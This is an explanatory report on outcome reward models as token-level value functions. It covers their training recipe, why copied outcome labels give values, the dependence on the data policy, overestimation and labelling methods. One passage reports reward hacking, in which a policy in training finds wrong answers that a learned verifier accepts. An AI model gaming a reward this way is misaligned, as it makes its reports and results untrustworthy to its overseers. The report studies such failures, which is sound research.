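# Outcome Reward Models as Value Functions: How They Are Trained, Tested and Used, and Where Their Errors Come From

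## Policies, value functions and reward models

An outcome reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra output, that reads a solution to a problem. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. It learns from finished solutions, each marked right or wrong as a whole, without labels for the individual steps. Researchers use such models to pick the best of several answers, find where a solution went wrong, guide a search through possible solutions, and supply feedback in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

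In reinforcement learning, a running prediction of this kind is called a value function. The connection is useful because a value has an exact definition. If the output after the fortieth token is 0.6, about six in ten completions from that point should be correct, which can be tested by generating completions. This test only makes sense if we specify which model generates the completions, so we first need to define some terms.

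### Text generation as a decision process

A reinforcement-learning problem has states, actions and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, starts with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions.

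*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to text one token at a time. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which consists of the problem and the part of the solution written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, and adding it to the prefix gives the next state. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token. When the model emits its end marker or reaches the length limit, it receives a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one. Earlier tokens earn no reward, and the final reward is not discounted for arriving late. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses the same symbols in an introduction for newcomers.

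In text generation, unlike in a physical environment, adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. An experimenter can therefore return to any prefix and have the policy complete it again, as many times as the compute budget allows. Each such completion, run to the end and graded, is called a rollout.

Lambert notes that many implementations treat the whole completion as a single action with a single reward. This is simpler to program, but it leaves no states between the problem and the finished answer, so there are no intermediate values to estimate.

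### Value, optimal value and advantage

The value of a prefix under a policy is the expected final reward if that policy writes the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_t] = P(R = 1 \mid s_t; \pi).$$

The second equality holds because the reward is 1 or 0, which makes the expected reward a chance of success. The optimal value is the same quantity with the best possible policy doing the writing, $V^{*}(s_t) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s_t)$. The advantage of a token is how much better it is than what the policy does on average from the same prefix. Since no reward arrives before the end, it is simply a change in value:

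$$A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t).$$

For the last token, the actual reward $R$ takes the place of $V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$.

Suppose a policy is partway through an algebra problem and its next token decides between two routes. It expands the brackets with probability 0.75, and 40% of its completions from there end correctly. It factorises with probability 0.25, and 80% of its completions from there end correctly. The value of the prefix is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Subtracting this value from each route's success rate gives an advantage of −0.1 for expanding and +0.3 for factorising.

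A second policy that always factorises, but is no more skilled on either route, has a value of 0.8 at the same prefix. The value of a piece of text therefore depends on the policy that continues it. The score of 0.4 after expanding does not mean that expanding was a mistake, since the algebra may be correct and the policy may just be prone to errors in long expressions. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) includes the same caveat that the expected outcome after continuation is not the intrinsic quality of the prefix.

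The optimal value in this example is 1 on either route. Nothing outside the policy is random, so the best possible policy succeeds from any prefix that can still lead to a correct answer, including one full of errors with room left to retract them. This makes the optimal value nearly useless for judging unfinished reasoning. The informative quantity is the value under a particular, fallible policy. Manvi and colleagues point out that estimating it requires knowing both what counts as a correct answer and how that policy tends to behave from the current prefix onward.

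### Two kinds of training target

A value network needs a training target for each prefix, but the true value is unavailable. Nikulkov compares the two standard substitutes. A Monte Carlo target is the actual outcome of the solution that contains the prefix, which gives the squared error $(V(s_t) - R)^2$. A bootstrapped target is the network's own estimate one token later, which gives $(V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}))^2$. The training code holds the later estimate fixed, so only the earlier one moves toward it. At the final token, the target is the real reward, because otherwise the estimates would not be tied to actual outcomes.

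The algebra example shows the drawback of each choice. At the prefix before the fork, Monte Carlo targets are zeros and ones with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the estimates one token later are accurate, the bootstrapped targets are 0.4 and 0.8, with the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.17. But if the network wrongly gives the prefix after expanding a value of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the bootstrapped targets average 0.725, while the Monte Carlo targets still average 0.5. More data at the fork will not correct this error until the later estimate improves. An outcome reward model ordinarily learns from Monte Carlo targets, because the training code copies the mark of the finished solution onto every token.

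### Critics, PPO and lambda

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to its size. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the best known of them for language models, also stops pushing on a token once its probability has already moved a set distance in the desired direction, typically 20%, from where it stood when the policy wrote the sample. PPO needs an advantage for every token, and it gets one from a critic, a second network that learns the policy's value function during the same training run. Generalized advantage estimation turns the critic's values into advantages by a weighted sum of differences,

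$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T} \lambda^{\,l-t}\,\delta_l, \qquad \delta_l = r_l + V(s_{l+1}) - V(s_l),$$

where $T$ is the last token, $r_l$ is zero until then, and the value after the end is zero. With λ = 0 only the first difference survives, so the advantage is the critic's own change of estimate across one token. With λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and what remains is $R - V(s_t)$, the actual outcome minus the critic's forecast. Take a solution that expanded the brackets and happened to succeed. At λ = 0 the expanding token gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. At λ = 1 it gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and it would have got −0.5 had the solution failed; over many rollouts these average to −0.1 as well, but any single one is mostly luck. If the critic mistakenly gives 0.7 after expanding, λ = 0 yields +0.2 every time and training reinforces the worse route, while the λ = 1 figure does not change at all.

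Intermediate settings depend on the critic more than they seem to. At 0.95, which Lambert gives as a common default, the weight on a later difference halves about every 14 tokens. In a solution of several thousand tokens, the real reward therefore has hardly any effect on the early tokens, which depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates.

### Three kinds of reward model

The thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer. Where no instrument can measure the reward, developers train a reward model to produce it. Three designs are called reward models.

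An outcome reward model is trained on complete solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect according to its final answer. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert traces the design to Cobbe et al. (2021), which introduced the GSM8K set of grade-school maths problems, and the name to Uesato et al. (2022). Some writers now use the term for any model that judges whether a completion is correct. This report uses it only for models trained as described above that make a prediction at every token.

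A process reward model trains on a label for each step. The labels can come from people, other language models or rollouts, and the source changes what the score means. If a step expands the brackets correctly but lowers the success rate of rollouts to 40%, a person checking the algebra will still mark it as correct, so a model trained on such labels does not estimate a value. A model trained on rollouts does, so it gives a lower score after the step than before it.

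A preference reward model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled by which one people (or another model) preferred. Its loss, $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, depends only on the gap between the preferred response's score $r_c$ and the rejected one's $r_r$. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a single score is not a probability. Training usually uses only the score at the last token, and the scores before it are close to noise. Nikulkov trained seven standard preference reward models and scored pairs of responses with each. The models scored the preferred response higher 84% to 93.5% of the time when given full responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each, where guessing gives 50%.

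Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models from value functions partly because an outcome model learns whether each token is correct, while a value function learns how much reward is still to come. This does not fit the loss in the same chapter, which labels every token of a solution with the final outcome. The output that minimises such a loss is the share of correct endings among training solutions that pass through the prefix, which is a value. Lambert's second reason is stronger. An outcome model learns offline from a fixed set of solutions, while a critic keeps learning from the policy in training. The outcome model's values are therefore those of its data policy, the policy that wrote those solutions, even when another policy uses the scores.

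### Three errors

Learned values can fail in ways that reinforcement learning and statistics described long before language models.

Overestimation occurs when a learned value is higher than the true value, typically because someone chose the highest of several noisy estimates. Thrun and Schwartz described it in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993) for Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate among the available next actions in its bootstrapped target. The same selection bias appears whenever a person or program keeps the top-scoring answer.

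A model is miscalibrated off the training distribution when its predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies on text unlike its training data. Ovadia and colleagues, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), tested many classifiers and found that calibration worsened as the test data moved further from the training data. Value estimates can also be wrong on familiar text if a different policy writes the rest. For example, a model that correctly gives 0.5 at the algebra prefix for its data policy is 0.3 too low for the policy that always factorises.

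Misassigned credit is reward or blame given to tokens that did not cause the result. Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), using games such as chess, where the player learns who won but many moves contributed. For language models, Manvi and colleagues give the example of a solution that includes a mistake, then a correction, and ends with the right answer. A method that spreads the final reward evenly over all tokens reinforces the mistake as well as the correction.

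An error in estimating value can also cause an error in assigning credit. The critic that gave 0.7 after expanding overestimated the value, so at λ = 0 the wrong token received credit.

### Where learned outcome models stand in 2026

For problems with checkable answers, a program now usually supplies the training reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as the usual tools. A checker for a maths problem can be a few lines of code that extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. Lambert reports that most such set-ups don't use a learned reward model, and describes outcome reward models as "a relatively niche area" of the literature.

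Outcome reward models are still useful where automatic checkers fail. Simple string comparison rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, and open-ended tasks have no reference answer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), learned verifiers can handle such outputs but have a larger attack surface, because a policy in training can find wrong answers that the verifier accepts and earn high reward for them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports large gains on hard-to-verify maths and physics problems from a reward model that reasons in text before it scores. This result supports learned judgement in general more than it supports the per-token outcome model, since the same paper criticizes models that output only a score for reward hacking and poor generalization to unfamiliar data.

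At test time, too, a checker that compares solutions against a known answer is no help if the user doesn't have that answer. Choosing among sampled solutions then requires another way to judge them. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), researchers have trained outcome reward models for this purpose, to select final answers.

The role of critic is less settled. An answer checker can't mark a half-finished solution, so token-level values have to come from a learned model or from many rollouts at each prefix. Yet the popular alternative to PPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the critic and compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. Lambert attributes this to the memory a critic needs and the lack of established practice for training a value function from a language model. Manvi and colleagues offer evidence that the problem was the quality of the critics.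 They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using PPO at λ = 0, where training depends entirely on the critic, and tested it on AIME 2025, a set of American competition problems. The model solved 11.5% of them when trained with an ordinary critic, and 29.3% when the critic could also read other rollouts for the same problem and their marks. With GRPO it solved 19.0%. The experiment used one small model, 1,024 training solutions and a fixed critic, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would last through a long run in which the policy keeps changing.

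## Training a reward model to predict correctness at every token

The standard training recipe comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team used GPT-3 models, which rarely recovered from a mistake partway through a solution. To work around this, they sampled many solutions to each problem and trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to pick one. Their GSM8K dataset has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic.

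### The recipe

1. Fine-tune a language model on the training problems and their human-written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator at a temperature of 0.7. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even likelier.
3. Compare each solution's final answer with the known answer, and label the solution 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
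4. Copy that label onto every token of the solution.
5. Start a second network from the generator's weights and train it for one epoch to predict the label at every token. Train it on ordinary next-token prediction at the same time.

Two epochs is a short fine-tuning run. In a test with a 6-billion-parameter generator, the accuracy of a single solution rose almost steadily over 100 epochs. The chance that at least one of 100 solutions was right peaked within the first few epochs and then declined, because the generator grew overconfident and its solutions covered fewer approaches. The verifier learns from the contrast between right and wrong solutions, so 100 nearly identical ones add little to its training.

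The verifier needs only two new parameters. Cobbe and colleagues reserved a special token in the vocabulary and took the prediction from that token's logit, the raw score a network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. One parameter shifts this logit and the other scales it. The other logits are still used to predict the next token.

The correctness loss covers only the solution's tokens, not the problem's. In the original recipe it is a squared error, and switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. The total loss adds the next-token loss with equal weight. Because there were 100 sampled solutions for every human-written one, the team repeated the human-written text 100 times to keep the mix even. Verifiers did better with the next-token loss than without it. Starting from the generator's weights also worked slightly better than starting from the original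 pretrained model. The team attributes both results to the verifier's familiarity with the kind of text it has to score. The next-token loss is optional, however, and Lambert notes that the later paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* trained the same kind of model without it.

Labelling the solutions takes little work. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) followed the recipe with open 7-billion-parameter models and labelled 747,300 solutions to 7,473 GSM8K problems by string comparison with the known answers. By their count, labelling each step of the same solutions would have taken about 2.6 million annotations.

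Labelling by final answer gives a 1 to a solution that happens to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This label is accurate for a model that predicts the chance of reaching the right answer, but wrong for one that judges whether the reasoning is sound.

### One prediction per token or one per solution

Cobbe and colleagues compared the token-level verifier with a solution-level verifier, which makes a single prediction after the last token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first, since predicting the result from the first few words is harder and noisier than judging a finished solution. It finished ahead and was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had started to overfit. They hypothesize that predicting throughout the solution trains the network to assess the reasoning, whereas a network that predicts only at the end can do well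 by memorizing each problem's answer. They also note that the token-level design "can be viewed as a token-level value function".

The token-level verifier's advantage largely disappeared with better regularization. The main experiments did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. With 20% dropout, the solution-level verifier performed about as well as the token-level one, which gained only slightly from dropout. The extra predictions therefore seem to have helped in choosing among finished answers mainly by preventing overfitting.

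The comparison also measured only how often the chosen answer was right, and a verifier could do well on that even if its scores in the middle of a solution were poor. The argument that the intermediate scores are meaningful comes from the loss rather than from this comparison.

### Why the scores are values

Suppose a prefix occurs in $n$ training solutions and $k$ of them end correctly. The network's output at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the network gives the prefix the same score $v$ all $n$ times. Under squared error, the prefix contributes

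$$L_{\text{sq}}(v) = k(1-v)^2 + (n-k)v^2$$

to the loss. The derivative is $2nv - 2k$, which is zero at $v = k/n$. Under cross-entropy, the contribution is

$$L_{\text{ce}}(v) = -k\log v - (n-k)\log(1-v).$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss, $-k/v + (n-k)/(1-v)$, is also zero at $v = k/n$. Each loss has a single minimum, so the best score under either is the fraction of the prefix's continuations that succeeded. Yu and colleagues prove the squared-error case this way and conclude that a model trained only on final outcomes is a value model for unfinished solutions.

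Take a prefix that occurs in 8 samples, 6 of them correct. The best score is 6/8 = 0.75, and the loss rises on either side of it:

| Score given to the prefix | Total squared error | Total cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.55 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.68 | 5.24 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | infinite |

Even the best score leaves a loss well above zero, because the same text led to success six times and failure twice. Absolute error would have a different minimum. Its total would be $6(1-v) + 2v$, which keeps falling until $v = 1$, so a model trained on it would output the more common result instead of the chance of success.

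The fraction 6/8 is itself only an estimate of the policy's true success rate. Its standard error is about 0.15, and Yu and colleagues note that the precision depends on the sampling. Nikulkov proves a more general result that covers the whole distribution of solutions instead of a finite sample. Applied to correctness labels, it says that for any scoring function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-V)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(V-f)^2\big],$$

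where $R$ is the outcome and $V$ the true value of the prefix. The first term on the right comes from the policy's randomness, and no model can reduce it. The second is the model's squared distance from the true value. If one model's squared error on fresh solutions is 0.02 lower than another's, its scores are therefore closer to the true values by exactly 0.02 in mean squared error. The loss alone doesn't show how far either model still has to go, because the size of the first term is unknown.

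### Prefixes that occur only once

The finite-sample proof treats the score of each prefix as a separate number that training can set freely. This is reasonable only for the opening words of a solution, which recur across many samples, because longer prefixes rarely recur. If a generator gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9, about 12 of the other 99 samples are expected to match a given solution through its first 20 tokens. The expected number falls to one half after 50 tokens and to about 0.003 after 100.

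For a prefix that occurs once, $k/n$ is either 0 or 1, so the proof, taken literally, implies that the best score is the label itself. A network that reached the minimum would have memorized how each training solution ended, and its scores would carry no information about the chance of success. Manvi and colleagues trained a critic that could output the label without memorizing it, because its input included the finished solution and its label. Its training loss fell to zero, but on new problems its scores had zero correlation with those of their best critic, which reads other rollouts.

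The scores are therefore useful only because the network doesn't reach this minimum. Training for a single epoch helps because the network sees each solution only once, but it still sees 100 solutions to each problem and can memorize the problem's correct answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained on small sets of problems, using a verifier was no better than taking a single answer from the fine-tuned generator, and they suspect this kind of memorization was the cause.

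A network that hasn't memorized the labels averages over prefixes that it can't tell apart. Suppose 1,000 different prefixes each occur once. Half have a true value of 0.9, and the other half contain a subtle slip and have a true value of 0.3. About 600 of the solutions succeed, so a network that doesn't detect the slip gives every prefix a score of 0.6. This score is calibrated for the group but wrong by 0.3 for every prefix in it. It also doesn't change at the token where the slip occurs, so it doesn't show where the solution went wrong. More solutions from the same problems would make the 0.6 more precise, but they would separate the two halves only if the network also learned from them to detect the slip.

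A 100-token solution has 100 labels, but they all record the same outcome. If a good opening precedes an arithmetic error, every token of that opening gets a 0. Only other solutions with similar openings and better endings can correct this. The number of independent observations is therefore closer to the number of solutions than to the number of tokens. This may be why Cobbe and colleagues quadrupled the batch size when they added dropout to the token-level verifier. They cited the verifier's harder objective and the noise from dropout.

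Once the policy has written its final answer, the true value is 0 or 1. The verifier doesn't have the answer key, so a score of 0.7 at that point reflects its uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. Earlier in the solution, the score also reflects the chance that the policy will make a mistake later.

To try to separate the two, Manvi and colleagues trained critics on the same low-noise targets and varied only the extra information each received. On new problems, the scores of a critic with no extra information correlated at 0.57 with those of their best critic. Giving a critic the correct answer raised this to 0.70. The correct answer therefore closed only part of the gap, and the rest presumably came from not knowing how the policy would continue.

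They also compared the predictions of an ordinary critic, trained on outcome labels at every token, with the results of new rollouts. They took nine evenly spaced positions in each of 16 solutions and ran eight rollouts from each position. The average error was 0.17 in the first third of a solution, 0.29 in the middle third and 0.05 in the last third. They describe these figures as squared errors. If they are, the critic did worse in the middle third than a model that always outputs 0.5, whose squared error cannot exceed 0.25. The sample is small, but it shows that training on the right loss doesn't guarantee accurate values.

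Nikulkov found a different error pattern in preference reward models trained with added losses that push every token's score toward the final score. If each intermediate score were the exact expectation of the final score given the text so far, the error (the final score minus the intermediate score) would be uncorrelated with the intermediate score. In these models the error tended to increase with the intermediate score, which means they were not making full use of the text they had read.

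The proof also requires every occurrence of a prefix to count equally. In the loss that Lambert writes down, each solution's token losses are first divided by the solution's length, so a token in a short solution counts for more. Suppose the six correct solutions in the earlier example are 100 tokens long and the two wrong ones are 200. The best score for their shared prefix then becomes

$$\frac{6/100}{6/100 + 2/200} \approx 0.86$$

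instead of 0.75. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, this weighting makes the model too optimistic. Lambert's sample code averages over all the tokens in a batch instead, which gives the tokens of a batch equal weight and largely avoids the problem.

### The same prefix under a weak and a strong policy

The fraction $k/n$ is the success rate of whichever policy wrote the samples. Cobbe and colleagues show several solutions to a problem in which Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. Three of them start almost identically, with $x$ for Brad's share and $4x$ for Jeff's. The one from the 6-billion-parameter model then makes an algebra mistake. Of the two from the 175-billion-parameter model, one gets as far as $5x = 100$ but concludes that $x$ is 25, and the other reaches the correct answer, 80 dollars.

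We can't estimate probabilities from three hand-picked samples, so the numbers in the following tree are invented. Each number is the chance of taking its branch from the point above.

```
Brad gets x, Jeff gets 4x                  weak    strong
├─ writes x + 4x = 100                     0.5     0.9
│  ├─ answers 80 (right)                   0.6     0.9
│  └─ makes a slip (wrong)                 0.4     0.1
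└─ writes an incorrect equation            0.5     0.1
   ├─ notices and answers 80 (right)       0.0     0.5
   └─ carries on (wrong)                   1.0     0.5
```

For the weak policy, the value of the opening is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30. For the strong policy, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. A reward model trained on one policy's solutions should score the opening at that policy's value.

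The strong policy has a 0.5 chance of reaching the correct answer after writing an incorrect equation, which is higher than the weak policy's chance after an opening with no errors. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether the text contains an error unless we also know which policy's solutions the reward model was trained on.

A reward model trained on solutions from several policies may learn scores that don't match any one policy's success rate. With equal numbers of solutions from the two policies, the best score for the opening is 0.58. After the incorrect equation, it is only 0.08, because five out of six solutions that reach this point come from the weak policy. The strong policy would still reach the correct answer half the time from there, but the model would give its solution the same score of 0.08.

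The sampling settings are also part of the policy. Yu and colleagues sampled from the 50 most likely tokens at each position, at a temperature of 0.7, and stopped after 400 tokens. A reward model trained on these samples estimates the generator's value under those settings. At a higher temperature, the same generator might make more mistakes, so the same prefix might have a lower value.

The generator produces the verifier's training samples on the same problems it was fine-tuned on, so it probably solves them more often than it would solve new ones. A verifier trained on these samples may therefore overestimate the chance of a correct answer on new problems, even when the same generator writes the solutions.

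The dependence on a policy was known before verifiers were introduced. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) describes a function that predicts the eventual outcome of a text from each prefix. The function depends on the text-generating model if that model wrote the training samples. According to the paper, it is independent of the model if the samples come from the original training set, but its predictions then still depend on a policy, which is how the people who wrote that set continue a text.

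In the original experiments, Cobbe and colleagues coloured solutions by the verifier's score at each token. The score for a correct solution started out uncertain and rose as the work progressed, which they attribute to the large share of wrong solutions in the training data. A value function should behave the same way, because before any work is written, the best forecast is the data policy's usual success rate on such problems.

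The second observation is that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The team suggests that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues to separate a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones. These cues may be useless on another model's solutions, which would make the scores less reliable there, apart from any difference in true values.

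### Why Q-learning's overestimation is absent from training

This training avoids the overestimation to which Q-learning is prone. In full, Q-learning's bootstrapped target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Thrun and Schwartz examined what happens when the estimates contain random errors that average zero. Suppose $n$ actions have the same true value and each estimate has an independent error, spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The maximum tends to select an action whose error is positive, so on average the target is too high by

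$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With five actions, errors of up to 0.1 and no discounting, the average excess is 0.067. It is largest when the actions are equally good, and it is zero when one action is so much better that errors can't change the ranking.

Van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010) that the same thing happens when random rewards are the only source of error. The average of an action's observed rewards is an unbiased estimate of its value, but the highest of several such averages is biased upward. He tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option to walk away. A one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at more than 22 dollars.

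In a robot simulation, Thrun and Schwartz often saw one of their less successful networks learn values that were too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. An error that large requires bootstrapping as well as taking the maximum over estimated action values. Q-learning uses each inflated estimate in the target for the state before it, where another maximum can add to the error. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes the result as systematic overestimation that can persist throughout training.

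The target for an outcome reward model is the outcome $R$. It contains no maximum, because the label records what happened after the token the policy sampled. It also contains none of the network's estimates, so a score that is too high at one prefix doesn't affect the label at another, as at the fork in the algebra example. Thrun and Schwartz recommended including actual rewards in the targets to reduce overestimation, and Monte Carlo targets consist entirely of actual rewards.

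Individual scores can still be too high, but training doesn't make them too high on average. Under cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output's shift parameter is the sum of (score − label) over all training tokens, and this sum is zero at the minimum. The average score therefore equals the share of tokens with label 1, so scores that are too high on some prefixes are offset by scores that are too low on others. This balance holds for the training data but can fail on new problems or with another policy.

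Q-learning uses the maximum to estimate how well the best possible policy would do, even from data that a worse policy produced. An outcome reward model leaves out the maximum, so it can't do this.

Choosing the solution with the highest score also involves taking a maximum, so the chosen score tends to be too high. Suppose 100 solutions each have a true chance of 0.5 of being correct, and the model's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. By the same formula, the highest score will average about 0.598, although the solution with that score is no more likely to be correct than the others. With real verifiers, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall once they chose from more than 400 solutions per problem. Unlike in Q-learning, this overestimate doesn't grow from one update to the next, because the inflated score isn't used as a training target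 unless a developer makes it one.

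## Choosing the training labels and the loss

Labels copied from the final outcome are right on average but individually noisy. A developer can let the network average out this noise, draw more samples, or replace part of the label with the model's own later scores. If only finished solutions need scores, a label at the last token may be enough.

| Label | Standard deviation at a true value of 0.5 | Extra sampling | Main weakness |
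|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome at the last token only | no label before the end | none | earlier scores are untrained |
| Outcome copied to every token | 0.5 | none | noise |
| Mean of 8 rollouts from the prefix | 0.18 | 8 completions per labelled prefix | cost |
| The model's own score one token later | 0.17 in the algebra example | none | copies the model's errors |

### The last token or every token

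*Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) compared training with the label at only the last token and training with the label at every token on four text classification tasks. One task was to sort medical abstracts into 23 topics. After reading only four tokens, the model trained on last-token labels chose the right topic 16.7% of the time, barely more than the 16.0% from always choosing the most common topic. The model trained with the label at every token reached 30.5%. On complete texts, the accuracy of the two methods differed by no more than about one percentage point on all four tasks.

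This agrees with what Cobbe and colleagues found once they added dropout. Training with a label at every token barely changes the scores of finished texts, but without those labels the scores of unfinished texts mean very little.

### Paying for rollouts

The mean of $N$ rollouts from a prefix has the same expected value as a single outcome, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$. When the true value $V$ is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 for one rollout, about 0.18 for eight and about 0.09 for 32. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that no other unbiased estimate based on the same rollouts has a lower variance, so any further improvement needs more rollouts or information from another source.

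The compute needed depends on how many prefixes get rollouts. For a 200-token solution with five steps of equal length, eight rollouts from the end of each of the first four steps add about 3,200 tokens, 16 times the solution's length. Eight rollouts from every token would add about 159,000 tokens, or 800 times its length, so developers usually label steps instead of tokens.

The same 3,200 tokens would be enough to generate 16 more complete solutions, each with an outcome label at every token. Those labels are noisier, but they cover more ways of solving the problem, and the noise doesn't change where the loss is lowest. Rollouts have an advantage if the network memorizes its training data, because a memorized "5 out of 8" for a prefix is close to the prefix's value, while a single memorized outcome is not.

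The success rate can serve directly as the target. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a model trained this way with cross-entropy on about 200,000 sampled solutions. The gradient of this loss with respect to the output's logit is the score minus the label, so a label of 0.5 produces a large gradient when the score is 0.95. The paper's claim that uncertain labels near 0.5 naturally produce weaker gradients is therefore not generally true. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) lists hard labels as an alternative, but the usual kind counts a step as good if any rollout succeeds, so it no longer estimates the value.

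### Getting more from the same samples

Sampled solutions to a problem often begin with the same words, so one opening can already have several outcomes. *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels each token with the share of correct solutions among all samples that have the same text up to and including that token. Suppose three solutions share an opening and only one of them is correct. Every token of the opening gets 1/3. When a wrong solution branches off, its remaining tokens get 0, and the tokens the other two still share get 1/2. After those two diverge, the remaining tokens of the wrong solution get 0 and those of the correct one get 1. This method needs no more samples than ordinary outcome labels do.

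The paper presents these pooled labels as more direct supervision than copied outcomes. Under squared error, however, the two have the same optimum. For a prefix with $k$ correct solutions out of $n$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - v)^2 = n\left(v-\frac{k}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{k(n-k)}{n}.$$

The left side is the loss with copied outcomes. The first term on the right is the loss with pooled labels, and the second doesn't depend on the score $v$. The two losses therefore have the same gradient when summed over the whole dataset. Pooling can make individual batches less noisy, but only in the shared openings, since a prefix that occurs once gets the same label either way.

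The reported gains are modest but fairly consistent. Lee and colleagues tested four generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. When the reward model picked one of 256 complete answers, training it on pooled labels raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.7 points over an outcome reward model. When it guided a step-by-step search, the gain was 0.7 to 1.0 points. On 500 harder problems from the MATH dataset, search accuracy rose from 36.8% to 39.3% with one generator and from 42.4% to 45.0% with another. When the reward model picked from complete answers to these problems, accuracy rose by 1.0 point with the first generator and fell by 0.4 with the second.

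Lee and colleagues also measured how far the scores were from the true values. The root mean squared error fell from 0.281 to 0.258 with one generator and from 0.247 to 0.241 with another. They estimated the true values by pooling 256 solutions per test problem in the same way, so the estimate for a prefix that occurred once was the outcome of the one solution containing it. Much of the remaining error may therefore be noise in these estimates.

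Pooling uses outcomes from the same prefix. Sun and colleagues also use the rollouts from the next step. The value of a prefix equals the average value after the next step, so the success rate measured one step later is also an unbiased estimate of the current value, as long as the policy itself chose that step. Their combined label is $c\,\hat V_n + (1-c)\,\hat V_{n+1}$, where $\hat V_n$ and $\hat V_{n+1}$ are the success rates at the two steps. Its variance is

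$$c^2\,\frac{V_n(1-V_n)}{N} + (1-c)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_{n+1}(1-V_{n+1})]}{N} + \mathrm{Var}[V_{n+1}]\right).$$

The last term is the price of using the later step, because the next step may be unusually good or bad.

In the algebra example, the value is 0.5 before the fork and either 0.4 or 0.8 after it. With eight rollouts at each point, the variance is 0.031 for the current estimate alone and 0.058 for the later one alone. The best mixture gives the current estimate a weight of 0.65 and has a variance of 0.020. The current estimate alone would need about 12 rollouts to reach that variance. In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, mixing made eight rollouts about as effective as ten.

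The best weight depends on quantities that the method has to estimate during training, and it keeps the original label if no mixture seems better. The claim that the labels are unbiased holds for a fixed weight, so choosing the weight from these estimates weakens it. If all eight rollouts succeed, the estimated variance is zero and the label stays at 1, which happens 43% of the time when the true value is 0.9.

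The main result comes from picking the best of 32 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. With a verifier built on a DeepSeek model, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8%, compared with 23.0% for a verifier trained with squared error. With a verifier built on a Qwen model, accuracy stayed at 29.0%. A fixed weight of 0.9 also reached 25.8% with the DeepSeek model, so this gain did not require adaptive weights. They did better than the fixed weight when choosing from 128 answers (26.6% against 25.8%).

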